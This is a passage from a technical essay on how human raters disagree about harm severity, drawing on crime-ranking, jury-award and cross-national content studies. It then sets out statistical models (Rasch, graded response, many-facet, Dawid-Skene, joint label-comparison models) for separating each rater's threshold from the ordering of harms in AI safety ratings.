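The same 530 people also chose a sentence for each crime from 30 options, from no liability to the death penalty. One pair of crimes was a fatal attack by a pit bull and the death of a baby in a car. In the group that read the original descriptions, 78% thought the baby's death deserved more punishment, but they disagreed widely on how much. The average sentence was 12 years, and no more than 15% of the group chose any one option. The range within one standard deviation of the average was about 5 to about 35 years. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein cite a 1980 study by Blumstein and Cohen, which also found that people agreed on the relative severity of sentences but disagreed on their absolute length.

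People seem to have ranked the crimes alike, with some people harsher than others about every crime. But the wide spread on each crime could also arise if different people were harsh about different crimes, or if some would have chosen a different sentence a week later. The high *W* makes the first explanation plausible, since most people must have raised their sentences as the crimes got worse, but the standard deviations can't confirm it.

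Jones and colleagues separate how crimes rank from how severely they are punished. A society first sets the punishment for the worst crime, which might be death, life in prison or 15 years, and then ranks other crimes below it. Robinson argues in *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal* that once this top punishment is set, the ranking determines each sentence, because there are many distinguishable cases and few meaningfully different punishments.

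That argument needs an extra assumption about how the cases are spread along the scale. Two people can rank crimes the same way and agree on a maximum sentence of life in prison, yet one gives a burglar a year and the other gives him ten, because the first reduces sentences more steeply for less serious crimes.

### Cases chosen for agreement

In *Some Realism about Punishment Naturalism (with Responses)*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2010) object that other research finds deep disagreement over which acts are wrong and how wrong they are. One of their examples is a man who steals a bus ticket from a wealthy passenger to avoid missing his best friend's wedding. People who agree that theft is wrong may still disagree about whether he had a good enough excuse.

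In their reply, *Realism, Punishment, and Reform*, Robinson, Jones and Kurzban (2010) concede that the agreement is limited. They had built the 24 crimes only from principles they knew almost everyone accepted, such as that injuring a person is worse than damaging property and that causing harm on purpose is worse than causing it recklessly. In one description, John steals a clock radio from a car. They would expect less agreement if he had stolen the ashes of the owner's father instead, because people differ on how much ashes matter.

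They also define the "core" of wrongdoing as the cases on which people agree strongly, so people agree about the core by definition. The empirical finding is that the core includes ordinary cases of theft and violence. A second study in the 2007 article found disagreement about drunk driving, drug offences, date rape, prostitution and abortion, among others.

Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010) argue in *A Core of Agreement* that evaluations of wrongdoing vary significantly between cultural groups, and they quote the concession about how the cases were built. They seem right that a *W* from uncontroversial cases is weak evidence of agreement on cases in general. The crime study therefore probably overstates how much people agree on typical cases. Safety data sets such as AIMS and DIVE probably understate it, because their makers favoured uncertain or disputed items.

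### Outrage and dollars

American juries can order a company to pay punitive damages, an extra sum meant as punishment, and the amounts vary widely. Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages*, which describes a book on how juries set these sums, mentions two identical cases against BMW, heard by the same judge in the same Alabama court. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none.

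Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, gave personal injury cases to people eligible for jury service. Participants largely agreed on how outrageous the defendant's conduct was and how severe the punishment should be, but their dollar awards were erratic. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, reported the same contrast for cases about faulty products, in which participants rated outrage and punishment from 0 to 6.

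The researchers point out that judgments on scales without an upper limit are often erratic. Each juror has to decide how many dollars a given amount of outrage is worth. Suppose Gus and Hana both rate three cases 2, 4 and 5 for outrage. Gus awards $20,000, $200,000 and $500,000, while Hana awards $1 million, $10 million and $25 million. They agree on the order of the cases and on the ratios between the awards. But if Hana decides the mildest case and Gus decides the worst, the defendant in the mildest case pays twice as much as the defendant in the worst.

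Jurors may disagree about dollars partly because they rank the cases differently, not only because they use different conversion rates. Awards also depended strongly on how badly the plaintiff was hurt and how large the company was, and jurors may weigh those facts differently.

Like graded harm ratings, the 0-to-6 scores don't show the point at which people would say a company should start to pay.

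Discussion doesn't seem to make the awards more alike. The later book reports experiments with more than 600 mock juries and over 8,000 people. According to Feigenson's review, *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, awards became both larger and more variable when people deliberated as a jury.

### Agreement between averages and between people

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein also formed artificial juries by combining the separate judgments of twelve people chosen at random. Combined judgments agree better than individual ones because personal differences partly cancel out. If two people's ratings correlate at *r*, and their differences are random, then the averages of two separate groups of *n* people correlate at

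*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

| Two people | Two groups of 12 | Two groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Two groups of 100 can therefore agree almost perfectly even when any two of their members agree very little. The category averages in *DisaBench* raised the same problem, except that they averaged over prompts instead of people.

The broadest evidence for a shared moral ordering comes from national averages. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 70,000 visitors to a website, with at least 200 from each country. Each visitor judged three dilemmas in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, a man can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and the boxcar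 stops only because it hits the one. In Footbridge, the man has to push a large person in front of the boxcar to stop it.

In all 42 countries, people accepted sacrificing one person most often in Switch, less often in Loop and least often in Footbridge, with national rates averaging 81%, 72% and 51%. But overall acceptance varied between countries. Americans, for example, were much more willing to make the sacrifice than people in China or Japan. Acceptance was higher in countries where people find it easy to form new relationships, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three dilemmas. Awad and colleagues suggest that expressing an unpopular view is riskier where friends are hard to replace. If so, some of the difference between countries may reflect what people are willing to say.

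The national rates don't show how many individuals share the ordering. In a country with exactly the average rates, if everyone shared the ordering and answered consistently, 51% would accept all three sacrifices, 21% only Switch and Loop, 9% only Switch, and 19% none. People would then differ only in their thresholds. If people's answers to the three dilemmas were instead statistically independent, 28% of people would break the order at the same national rates, for example by accepting Footbridge and rejecting Loop. Up to 47% could break it without changing the rates. Everyone in the sample judged all three dilemmas and the data are public, so researchers can count the violations directly.

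The sample was also unusual. Among the roughly 20,000 visitors who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. So visitors from different countries may have been more alike than the general populations of those countries are.

Small samples can have the opposite effect and make countries seem to disagree about the order. An earlier project, Many Labs 2, compared Switch and Loop in 19 countries, and in two of them people seemed to prefer Loop. The samples from those two countries had a median of only 39 people per dilemma, and neither difference was statistically significant.

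### Harmful content in eight countries

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, found much less agreement on how to rank harms, although they too compared national averages. They surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam about 66 types of content, from clickbait to child exploitation. Each person saw half of the types and said how much they would fine someone who posted each one and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately.

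People could express larger differences with money than on an ordinary rating scale. In the United States, the average amount for child exploitation images was almost 15 times the average for clickbait, but the ratio was only 1.88 on a five-point scale of how upsetting the content was. To avoid the problem that Gus and Hana illustrate, the researchers rescaled each person's amounts so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 550,000. This made the answers comparable across currencies but removed most of the information about who was harsher overall, so the study mainly measures how people ordered the harms.

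Rank correlations between countries ranged from 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) to 0.89 (India and the Philippines). About 100 people in each country judged each type, so if the ratings of two people in the same country correlated at only 0.1, chance would limit the correlation between countries to about 0.92 even if their underlying orderings were identical. India and the Philippines may therefore share nearly the same ordering, while Egypt and Vietnam probably don't. Jiang and colleagues sorted the eight countries into five clusters, but these were barely distinct (0.13 on a measure where 1 means clear separation).

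The table shows how much countries differed on eight of the nine broad topics. Each figure is a country's median rank for the types of content in that topic, where 1 is the most severe and 66 the least.

| Topic | Ranked most severe by | Ranked least severe by |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to vulnerable groups, such as children | United States (5.5) | Egypt (18.5) |
| Financial harm | Vietnam (15) | Egypt (22) |
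| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | Egypt (15) | Turkey (42) |
| Sexual content | Egypt (21.5) | Vietnam (43.5) |
| Regulated goods, such as drugs | Vietnam (23) | Egypt (48.5) |
| Violence | United States (23) | Philippines (46) |
| Self-harm | Indonesia (23.5) | Vietnam (40.5) |
| Platform abuse and spam | Indonesia and Vietnam (56.5) | Egypt and Turkey (61.5) |

Egyptian and Vietnamese respondents disagreed in the same way as Ben and Cleo. The Egyptians considered sexual content worse than the sale of regulated goods, and the Vietnamese thought the opposite.

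Countries agreed most about the top and bottom of the list and least about the middle. Clickbait's rank differed by only one place across countries, while the ranks of self-injury depictions and content that sexualises minors differed by as many as 45.

Some of the disagreement in the middle may be due to chance. On the researchers' fitted growth curves, moving up ten places raises average severity by only about 16% in India and 36% in Vietnam, so sampling error could easily move a type several places. A gap of 45 places is harder to attribute to chance, because it means severity differs by a factor of between two and four. For 18 of the 66 types, the highest and lowest national ranks were at least 33 places apart.

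The rescaling hides whether some countries consider everything more harmful. *Online Harassment in Majority Contexts* (Schoenebeck, Batool and colleagues, 2023) surveyed nearly 4,000 people in 14 countries and found that people in every other country perceived more harm from online harassment than Americans did. All the countries rated sharing sexual photos without consent as harmful, but people outside the United States saw more harm in insults and rumours, especially harm to a family's reputation. If that gap is larger than the gap for other kinds of harassment, the countries rank the harms differently as well as rating them at different levels.

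### Which wrongs people put in the same order

People seem to rank wrongs in the same order when the wrongs differ clearly in how much they hurt someone or in how deliberate they are. This includes theft and violence in the crime study, at least when the cases aren't close. For the three dilemmas and the extremes of online content, the evidence of a shared order comes from comparing countries rather than individuals.

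People disagree more often about how to rank offenses involving drugs, sex and abortion, where they also disagree about whether the conduct is wrong at all. Someone who thinks selling marijuana harms nobody will rank it below shoplifting, while someone who thinks it ruins lives may rank it above assault. They disagree about the ordering, even if both say they disagree only about how strict to be. Robinson (2013), in *Disagreements about Justice*, attributes disagreement outside the core to facts whose meaning depends on culture, and to judgments that draw on personal values and life experience.

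Safety ratings cover both sorts of wrong. Two raters may rank responses that help with a burglary in the same order, differing only in how much detail they would allow, but rank responses about drugs or sex quite differently. If most of the responses were about theft and violence, the rank correlation over the whole set could still be high. It therefore makes sense to compare the rankings separately for each kind of harm before attributing the remaining disagreement to different thresholds.

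## Models that give each rater a threshold

A statistical model can jointly estimate each rater's threshold and the severity of harm in each response. Most such models come from educational testing, where some examiners mark more strictly than others. They predict ratings that nobody has collected yet, so we can check whether different thresholds explain a disagreement.

### Threshold and sensitivity

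The Rasch rule from earlier sections treats all raters as equally noisy. A more general rule lets them differ. Rater *r* flags response *i* with probability

σ(*a*ᵣ(θᵢ − τᵣ)),

where θᵢ and τᵣ are the response's harm severity and the rater's threshold, as before, and *a*ᵣ is the rater's sensitivity, or how sharply the chance of a flag rises with harm.

If a response has θ = 1 and two raters both have a sensitivity of 1, the rater with a threshold of 0 flags it 73% of the time and the rater with a threshold of 2 flags it 27% of the time. If both had a sensitivity of 3, the figures would be 95% and 5%, so their labels would depend almost entirely on their thresholds.

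Signal detection theory also separates sensitivity from threshold. An observer perceives each signal with some random noise and reports it if it seems stronger than a criterion, which corresponds to τ. The observer's sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between two signals in units of that noise. It corresponds to *a*ᵣ(θᵢ − θⱼ). Two radar operators can be equally good at telling aircraft from clutter and still report different numbers of aircraft because one has a lower criterion.

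We need responses at several levels of harm to tell threshold and sensitivity apart. The two raters below flag the middle response equally often.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, τ = 0 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| *a* = 2, τ = 0.5 | 27% | 73% | 95% |

The rule gives each response a single θ, so all raters with positive sensitivity share an ordering. Cleo orders the responses differently. Suppose the six responses have harm scores of 1 to 6 in Ana and Ben's order, and Cleo flags only the third and fourth. The curve that best fits her labels is flat, with a sensitivity of zero and a one-in-three chance of flagging any response. Under the model, she would appear to flag at random, although she is perfectly consistent. A low sensitivity can therefore mean either that a rater is careless or that they have a different view of harm.

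### Cutpoints for graded ratings

For graded ratings, each rater needs a cutpoint between every two neighbouring grades. In the graded response model, which the psychologist Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, the chance that rater *r* gives response *i* a grade of *k* or higher is

σ(*a*ᵣ(θᵢ − τᵣₖ)).

The chance of exactly grade *k* is the chance of *k* or higher minus the chance of *k* + 1 or higher. For a rater with a sensitivity of 1 and cutpoints at −1, 0, 1.5 and 3, a response with θ = 1 has a 12% chance of getting a 0, a 15% chance of a 1, 35% of a 2, 26% of a 3 and 12% of a 4. If a project counts 2 and above as unsafe, this rater's threshold is the second cutpoint, 0.

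Two raters' cutpoints can differ by a constant, so that one rater is stricter everywhere, or they can be spaced differently. A rater with cutpoints at −3, −1, 1 and 3 and another with cutpoints at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 have the same average. The second needs more harm to give at least a 2 but less harm to give at least a 4, so which rater is stricter depends on the lowest rating the project counts as unsafe.

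#### The many-facet Rasch model

Linacre's many-facet Rasch model, from 1989, allows only the constant difference. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to hate speech, with a survey that asks ten questions about each comment. In slightly changed notation, the model is

log(*P*(grade *k*) / *P*(grade *k* − 1)) = θᵢ − δ_q − αᵣ − *c*ₖ.

Here θᵢ is how hateful the comment is, and δ_q is the difficulty of question *q*. "Does this call for genocide?" is more difficult than "Is this insulting?" because a comment must be more hateful to get a high grade on the first question than on the second. Each rater *r* has their own αᵣ, and *c*ₖ is the step from grade *k* − 1 to grade *k*. Raising αᵣ moves all of that rater's cutpoints up by the same amount.

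αᵣ is usually called "rater severity", which is confusing here. In Sachdeva and Boudol's model, a rater with high severity has a high threshold for hatefulness and therefore flags fewer comments. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses nearly the same formula for the quality of summaries, where a rater with high severity gives lower marks and is strict in the ordinary sense. High severity lowers the grade in both models, but a high grade means a more hateful comment in the first and a better summary in the second. Anyone comparing published values should check which way the scale runs.

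Extensions remove some of the restrictions. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) adds a slope that depends on the rater and the question, much like *a*ᵣ. *Inter-rater and intra-rater Reliability*, in the Winsteps manual for Linacre's software, suggests giving each rater a separate rating scale, and therefore separate cutpoints.

#### Cutpoints in veterinary harm ratings

Separate cutpoints seem to matter for harm ratings. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) asked veterinary experts and students to rate, from 1 to 5, how much harm could follow if a claim in an AI answer were wrong and a vet acted on it. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.451, and a few pairs of annotators accounted for most of the disagreement. The researchers judged that simple averages would be misleading and fitted a partial credit model, which is related to the many-facet model and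 estimates separate cutpoints for each annotator.

Most annotators had similar overall levels, which the paper calls "harm sensitivity", but their cutpoints differed substantially. "Sensitivity" here means an annotator's average position on the scale, not the slope *a*ᵣ, which is the same for everyone in the partial credit model. A model that only shifted all of an annotator's cutpoints up or down together would have missed most of the difference in cutpoints.

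The paper reports a reliability of 0.99 for annotators and 0.76 for claims. The first figure means that the model can place the annotators in a stable order from strict to lenient, not that they agreed. Their ratings were also about as predictable as they should be under the model, and the researchers conclude that the differences between annotators are systematic. This predictability check rules out very erratic annotators, but a rater who orders a few kinds of claim differently could still pass it.

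One annotator's cutpoints came out in the wrong order. This can happen in Rasch models because each cutpoint marks where two neighbouring grades are equally likely, and a grade the rater seldom uses may not be the most likely choice anywhere on the scale. In Samejima's model the cutpoints are always in order, so a seldom-used grade would instead have its two cutpoints close together.

### Combining labels with comparisons

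Pairwise comparisons can't locate a threshold, and labels are a slow way to learn an ordering. A joint model uses both. We multiply the probabilities of all the labels by the probabilities of all the comparisons, and look for the values that make the product as large as possible:

*L* = ∏ *P*(label of *i* by *r*) × ∏ σ(*b*ᵣ(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

The first product runs over labels and includes the thresholds. The second runs over comparisons in which rater *r* picked *i* over *j* as more harmful, and has no thresholds. Both use the same θs, so the comparisons determine the distances between responses, and the labels determine where each rater's threshold falls among them. Comparisons have a separate sensitivity, *b*ᵣ, because people may be more consistent at one task than the other.

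Suppose comparisons place r1 to r6 at 1 to 6 on the scale. Ana flags four of them and Ben flags two. If both have a sensitivity of 1, the best estimate of each rater's τ is the value at which the model's expected number of flags equals the actual number, which is about 2.4 for Ana and 4.6 for Ben. With only six labels per rater, each estimate has a standard error of about 1.1, so the gap of 2.2 points could be due to chance. With sixty labels per rater over the same range, the standard error would fall to about 0.34, and a gap that size would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

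#### Published joint models

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, whose position the model learns from the data. For safety ratings, that item would be a response exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) uses the same idea for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with a separate precision for each format.

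Both models use one threshold for everybody. Goldberger and Rudi treat differences between evaluators as extra noise and leave personal thresholds to future work. This is reasonable for choosing the best few items from a pool, which is their purpose. They design their method so that it gets no credit for learning the pool's average quality, because raising every item by the same amount doesn't change which ones are best. For safety the priorities are reversed, because we want to know how far the responses are from the threshold. In either model, replacing the shared imaginary item with one for each rater would give the joint model above.

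Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, include a term for each judge's strictness. They combine comparisons in a Bradley-Terry model with scores in a many-facet Rasch model, and they applied the combined model to MT-Bench, a test of chatbots that uses GPT-4 as a judge. They publish estimates for the judge's preference for answers in a certain position, answers of a certain length and answers from its own model family, but not for its strictness.

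Reward models can also learn from both comparisons and labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains one on comparisons together with labels of "good", "normal" or "bad", each tied to a region of the score range. Adding the labels changed average benchmark results by less than one point. That isn't surprising, because such benchmarks mostly test whether a model scores the better response higher, which doesn't require a threshold.

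#### How many labels and how many comparisons

As with Guttman's scale, labels alone can reveal an ordering if raters' thresholds vary, but this takes many raters. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) assumes that raters share an ordering and label without noise. The number of raters needed to rank *n* items almost perfectly then grows with *n*², whereas the number of comparisons needed by a sorting procedure grows with *n* log *n*. For 100 responses, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 raters against fewer than 700 comparisons. Ranking takes even more raters if the thresholds are concentrated where there are few items.

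Once the order of 100 responses is known, seven labels are enough to find a noise-free rater's threshold. The threshold can fall in 101 places, and each well-chosen label roughly halves the number that remain. Villemaud and colleagues use a similar search to decide which items each new rater should see. Real raters need more labels because they are noisy near the threshold, but it still makes sense for a project to use comparisons to establish the order and then ask each rater to label responses close to where that rater's threshold seems to be.

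### What the data leave open

No amount of data determines the scale's origin or unit. As with comparisons alone, we can add a constant to every harm score without changing any prediction, but here we must add it to every threshold too. Doubling every θ and every τ while halving every sensitivity also leaves the predictions unchanged. Goldberger and Rudi point out this doubling equivalence in their model and fix the unit by choosing how widely the items vary. Fageot and colleagues fix the origin with a prior, an initial assumption that scores lie near zero. In the simplest version of their model, the estimated threshold is then minus a constant times the sum of the items' scores, so its value depends on the prior.

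We therefore can't interpret a rater's threshold of 1.3 by itself. Showing a few responses just below the threshold and a few just above it would be more useful.

#### Overlapping items

A more serious problem arises when raters judge separate batches. Suppose one rater flags 60% of one batch and another flags 20% of a different batch. The first rater may be stricter, or the first batch may be worse. We could add any constant to the first batch's harm scores and to the first rater's threshold, and the model would fit equally well. To compare the two raters' thresholds, we need them to have judged some of the same responses, or to be connected through other raters whose batches overlap.

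Comparisons can connect batches too, but only if some pairs include a response from each. Comparing only responses to the same prompt leaves a separate zero for every prompt. Labels help because a rater who keeps the same threshold across prompts provides a common reference point. The same problem arises in research on picture quality. *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons* found a strong linear relation between ratings and scores from comparisons, but the relation varied with the picture's content. Adding comparisons across different content made the scores more precise and brought the two methods' results closer together.

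#### Anchor items

The simplest way to guarantee overlap is to give every rater the same anchor items. If the anchors' harm scores are already known, each label is evidence about the rater's threshold. Anchors near the threshold are the most useful for estimating it. For a rater with a sensitivity of 1, labels on 40 anchors exactly at the threshold would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.32, compared with 0.74 for 40 anchors three points away. A new rater's threshold is unknown, so the first set of anchors should cover a wide range of harm scores.

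Sachdeva and Boudol used anchoring to place language models on a human scale. For 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, they fixed the comments' hatefulness scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, and estimated only the models' own terms. They also built a scale from the language models' ratings alone and linked it to the human scale by shifting the human scale until one question, about sentiment, had the same difficulty on both. If that question works differently for models than for people, every comparison of positions between the two scales is off by the same amount.

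AI raters need to be anchored again whenever they are updated. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve language models scored essays from a Brazilian exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the most and least strict were 219 points apart. The study also examined five version changes, and each shifted the model's strictness by more than chance would explain, the largest by 133 points. An update could therefore change how many responses a safety filter blocks even if the responses and the written policy stayed the same.

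Survey researchers use a version of anchor items for questions people answer about themselves. King, Murray and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government (*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, 2004). The Chinese respondents gave themselves higher ratings. Respondents also rated short descriptions of fictional people, called anchoring vignettes, and many Chinese respondents rated themselves below a fictional person with no political influence. After the researchers corrected for how people used the scale, the Mexican respondents had the higher ratings.

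The method assumes that raters apply the same standard to the vignettes as to everything else, and that they agree on where the vignettes lie on the scale. Raters might break the first assumption by taking extra care over items they recognise as a test. Cleo would break the second. She would look stricter than Ben if all the vignettes were demeaning remarks, and more lenient if they were all burglary advice. A set of vignettes should therefore include several kinds of harm. If a rater's threshold depends on which kind we use, that rater probably orders the harms differently.

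### Raters with few labels

Some raters supply only a handful of labels. If one of them flags all six responses, the best-fitting threshold is minus infinity, which is obviously too extreme a conclusion. The usual remedy is pooling. We assume that raters' thresholds follow a bell curve, estimate its mean and spread from everybody, and move each rater's estimate towards the mean. The share of the rater's own estimate that we keep is

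*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²),

where *s* is the standard deviation of thresholds among raters and *e* is the standard error of this rater's estimate.

With an average threshold of 3.5 and *s* = 1, the estimate of Ana's threshold from six labels, 2.4, gets a weight of 0.46 and moves to about 3.0. With sixty labels, the weight would be 0.9 and the estimate would move only to 2.5.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) used a model like this in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* for 252 people who rated chatbot conversations as safe, unsure or unsafe. The data contain about 400 ratings per person, so pooling should have changed the individual estimates very little. Pooling would matter more in DIVE, where each person rated about 50 images.

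Pooling makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can misrepresent unusual raters. Someone with a truly low threshold and few labels will look more typical than they are. Homan and colleagues also included gender, age, ethnicity and education, so their model moves each rater's estimate towards what it predicts for people with similar characteristics. This is useful for describing groups, but for a person with only three labels, the estimate would mostly reflect other people's answers.

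### One true label or a position on a scale

An older approach assumes that every item has one correct label and that raters sometimes get it wrong. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives each rater a table of error rates. For two labels, the table contains the chance of flagging a safe item and the chance of passing an unsafe one. The method alternates between estimating the correct labels from the current error rates, giving reliable raters more weight, and re-estimating the error rates from those labels.

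This method works well when raters judge a matter of fact, such as whether a patient has a disease. With harm judgments, it counts a difference in thresholds as an error. Suppose ten responses have harm scores from 1 to 10, and the method labels those scoring 7 to 10 unsafe. A strict rater who flags those scoring 5 to 10 then has a 33% false alarm rate, because they flag two of the six responses labeled safe.

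The model also spreads those false alarms evenly, so it gives response 1 the same 33% chance of a flag as response 6, although neither rater would ever flag response 1. Because it treats errors as independent once the correct label is known, it predicts that both raters will flag the same safe response only 11% of the time. They actually do so 33% of the time, because they flag the same two safe responses. If raters' supposed errors cluster on the same borderline responses, a scale with thresholds describes the raters better than error rates do.

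*Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement* (Uebersax, 1989) gives one method that treats the underlying trait as a set of separate classes, similar to Dawid and Skene's approach, and another that treats it as continuous. The continuous method draws on signal detection theory and item response theory, the family that includes the models in this section. *Quantitative methods for the analysis of observer agreement* (Uebersax, 1991) reviews these and other approaches, including Rasch models, and relates them to one another and to kappa. The choice between separate classes and a continuous trait depends on what raters are judging. Harm seems to come in degrees, so a continuous trait is the more natural starting point.

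Neither version can represent Cleo. *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010) can, because it describes each item with several numbers instead of one. Each annotator has a weight for each number, and says "yes" if the weighted sum, plus some noise, exceeds the annotator's threshold.

Suppose each response has a score for contempt and a score for practical help with crime. The nastier of the two demeaning remarks (r4) scores 3 for contempt and 0 for help, and the more detailed burglary advice (r6) scores 0 for contempt and 3 for help. Ben gives contempt a weight of 1 and help a weight of 2, so his total is 3 for the remark and 6 for the advice. Cleo reverses the weights, so her total is 6 for the remark and 3 for the advice. If both have a threshold of 3.5, Ben flags only the advice and Cleo flags only the remark. They are equally strict on this scale,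 so their disagreement comes entirely from the weights.

### Comparing three models on held-out ratings

We can now set up three models of the same data:

1. All raters share one ordering and one threshold.
2. All raters share one ordering, but each has a personal threshold.
3. Each rater has a personal threshold and personal weights for different kinds of harm.

A more flexible model always fits its training data at least as well as a simpler one, so the test has to use ratings left out of the fitting. We hide, say, a tenth of the labels at random, fit each model to the rest, and record the probability it gives each hidden label. The usual score is the average logarithm of these probabilities, which is 0 for perfect predictions and more negative for worse ones.

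Suppose half the raters in a pool have a threshold of 0 and half have a threshold of 4. For a response with θ = 2, the first model can only predict a 50% chance of a flag, which gives an average score of −0.69. The second model predicts 88% for the strict raters and 12% for the lenient ones, and scores −0.37. If the raters share an ordering, the third model would do no better than the second, and might do slightly worse because it has more to estimate.

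The first model also makes raters look noisier than they are. At θ = 4, this pool flags 74% of the time, whereas a single rater with a threshold of 2 would flag 88%. A model with one threshold can fit the pool only by lowering everyone's sensitivity.

We should hide individual labels rather than whole raters, because the second model can't estimate a threshold for a rater whose labels are all hidden. The third model must learn parameters that apply across responses, such as a weight for each kind of harm. If it fitted a separate harm score for every rater on every response, it could match all the training labels but couldn't predict the hidden ones.

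Hidden comparisons are especially useful. The first two models should predict them about equally well, because their formulas for comparisons have the same form and include no threshold. If the third model predicts them clearly better, the raters order some responses differently. Some repeated labels also help, because a rater's own consistency limits how well any model can predict that rater.

#### Two published comparisons

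Homan and colleagues made part of this comparison. All their models gave each rater a personal level. Some also let raters differ in how strongly they responded to a conversation's harmfulness, which an expert had judged on a four-point scale from "benign" to "extreme". Raters who differ in this way can order two conversations differently, so these models are a mild version of the third model.

The extra flexibility improved the total score for predicting left-out ratings by 39 points in one pair of models and by 38 in another. These totals cover tens of thousands of ratings, so the more flexible models gave a typical rating a probability only about 0.1% higher. Raters probably differed in how they responded to harm, but accounting for this hardly helped predict a typical label. The study didn't test a model with a single common threshold, so it doesn't show how much personal thresholds added.

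Scores are comparable only if the models predict the same set of ratings. For the expert-graded conversations, the simplest model, which left out demographics and degree of harm, scored thousands of points lower than the next one. Most of that gap is probably an artefact of missing data. Forty-four raters hadn't reported their ethnicity, and statistical software usually drops people with missing answers from models that use those answers. The simplest model would then have had more ratings to predict, and each additional rating lowers the total score. The share of variation explained rose only from 0.545 to 0.550.

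*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) concludes that much of the disagreement between its annotators is specific to particular items, but its model comparison does not seem to show this. The annotators scored how thoroughly evaluations of AI systems cover topics such as sensitive content. A model with terms for both items and annotators predicted left-out scores much better than one with annotator terms alone, by 88 points with a standard error of 10. Both annotators of an item appear to share the same item term, so the term would capture how the items differ, including differences that the annotators agree on. Detecting disagreement about how items rank would require a term for each combination of annotator and item, and repeated scores to separate that term from noise.

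### Do labels and comparisons measure the same thing?

A joint model assumes that raters judge the same quality when they label one response as when they compare two. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, cast doubt on this. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 for the overall quality of an early assistant's responses, separately asked which of two responses was better or whether they were equal, and checked whether the higher-rated response also won the comparison. The ratings and comparisons disagreed almost 60% of the time, both for people and for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

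Most of those conflicts involve a tie.

| | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

A single scale predicts many such ties, because a person who gives two slightly different responses the same grade may still prefer one when comparing them. The ties from GPT-3.5-Turbo also arose because the researchers asked it about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its answer changed.

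Opposite winners are harder to reconcile with a single scale. When people picked a winner in both formats, the winners differed 34% of the time. Noise could still explain this, because if each format independently favours the better response 78% of the time, the two will pick different winners 34% of the time. People weren't very consistent with one another in either format. A fourth annotator matched the majority of three others on 62.7% of comparisons, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Bansal and colleagues also found that the responses in conflicting pairs were closer in quality, where noise should have the most effect.

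Still, the two formats may draw attention to different qualities. In one example, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the responses marked the denser one down for not following the instructions. If this happens regularly, more data won't make the formats agree. The researchers' other main result is that each format favours systems trained on the same format. When people judged by comparison, a system trained on comparisons gained 11.2 percentage points over the original model, and one trained on ratings gained 5.3. When people judged by ratings, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0. With 553 test instructions, 4.3 and 5.0 are too close to show that the order of the two systems reversed, so the clearer finding is that ratings detected less of the improvement.

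Work on picture quality is more favourable to a single scale. *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues, 2019) merges the two kinds of data in one model. Goldberger and Rudi cite it as evidence that one scale fits human judgments well, provided each format has its own precision. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a data set on compressed video, similarly assumes a linear conversion from one set of scores to the other. However, people judging compressed pictures or video mostly look for visible flaws, and harm has more dimensions than that.

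The clinicians' task in the 2026 study by Elhassan and colleagues is closer to safety rating. When a clinician's two harmlessness grades differed, their choice contradicted the grades only about 7% of the time, far less than the 34% in the older study. One reason may be that the same clinician made both judgments, whereas Bansal and colleagues seem to have used at least some different people for the two tasks, so the conflicts they found may include ordinary disagreement between raters.

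A project with both comparisons and safety labels can test whether they measure harm on the same scale. It can estimate harm scores from the comparisons alone, use those scores to fit each rater's threshold and sensitivity to the labels, and examine the labels the model gets wrong. If the errors are scattered around each rater's threshold, one scale is probably good enough. If raters flag long or detailed responses more often than the comparisons predict, the two formats are measuring somewhat different things, and the model needs a separate harm score for each.

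## When one threshold per rater is not enough

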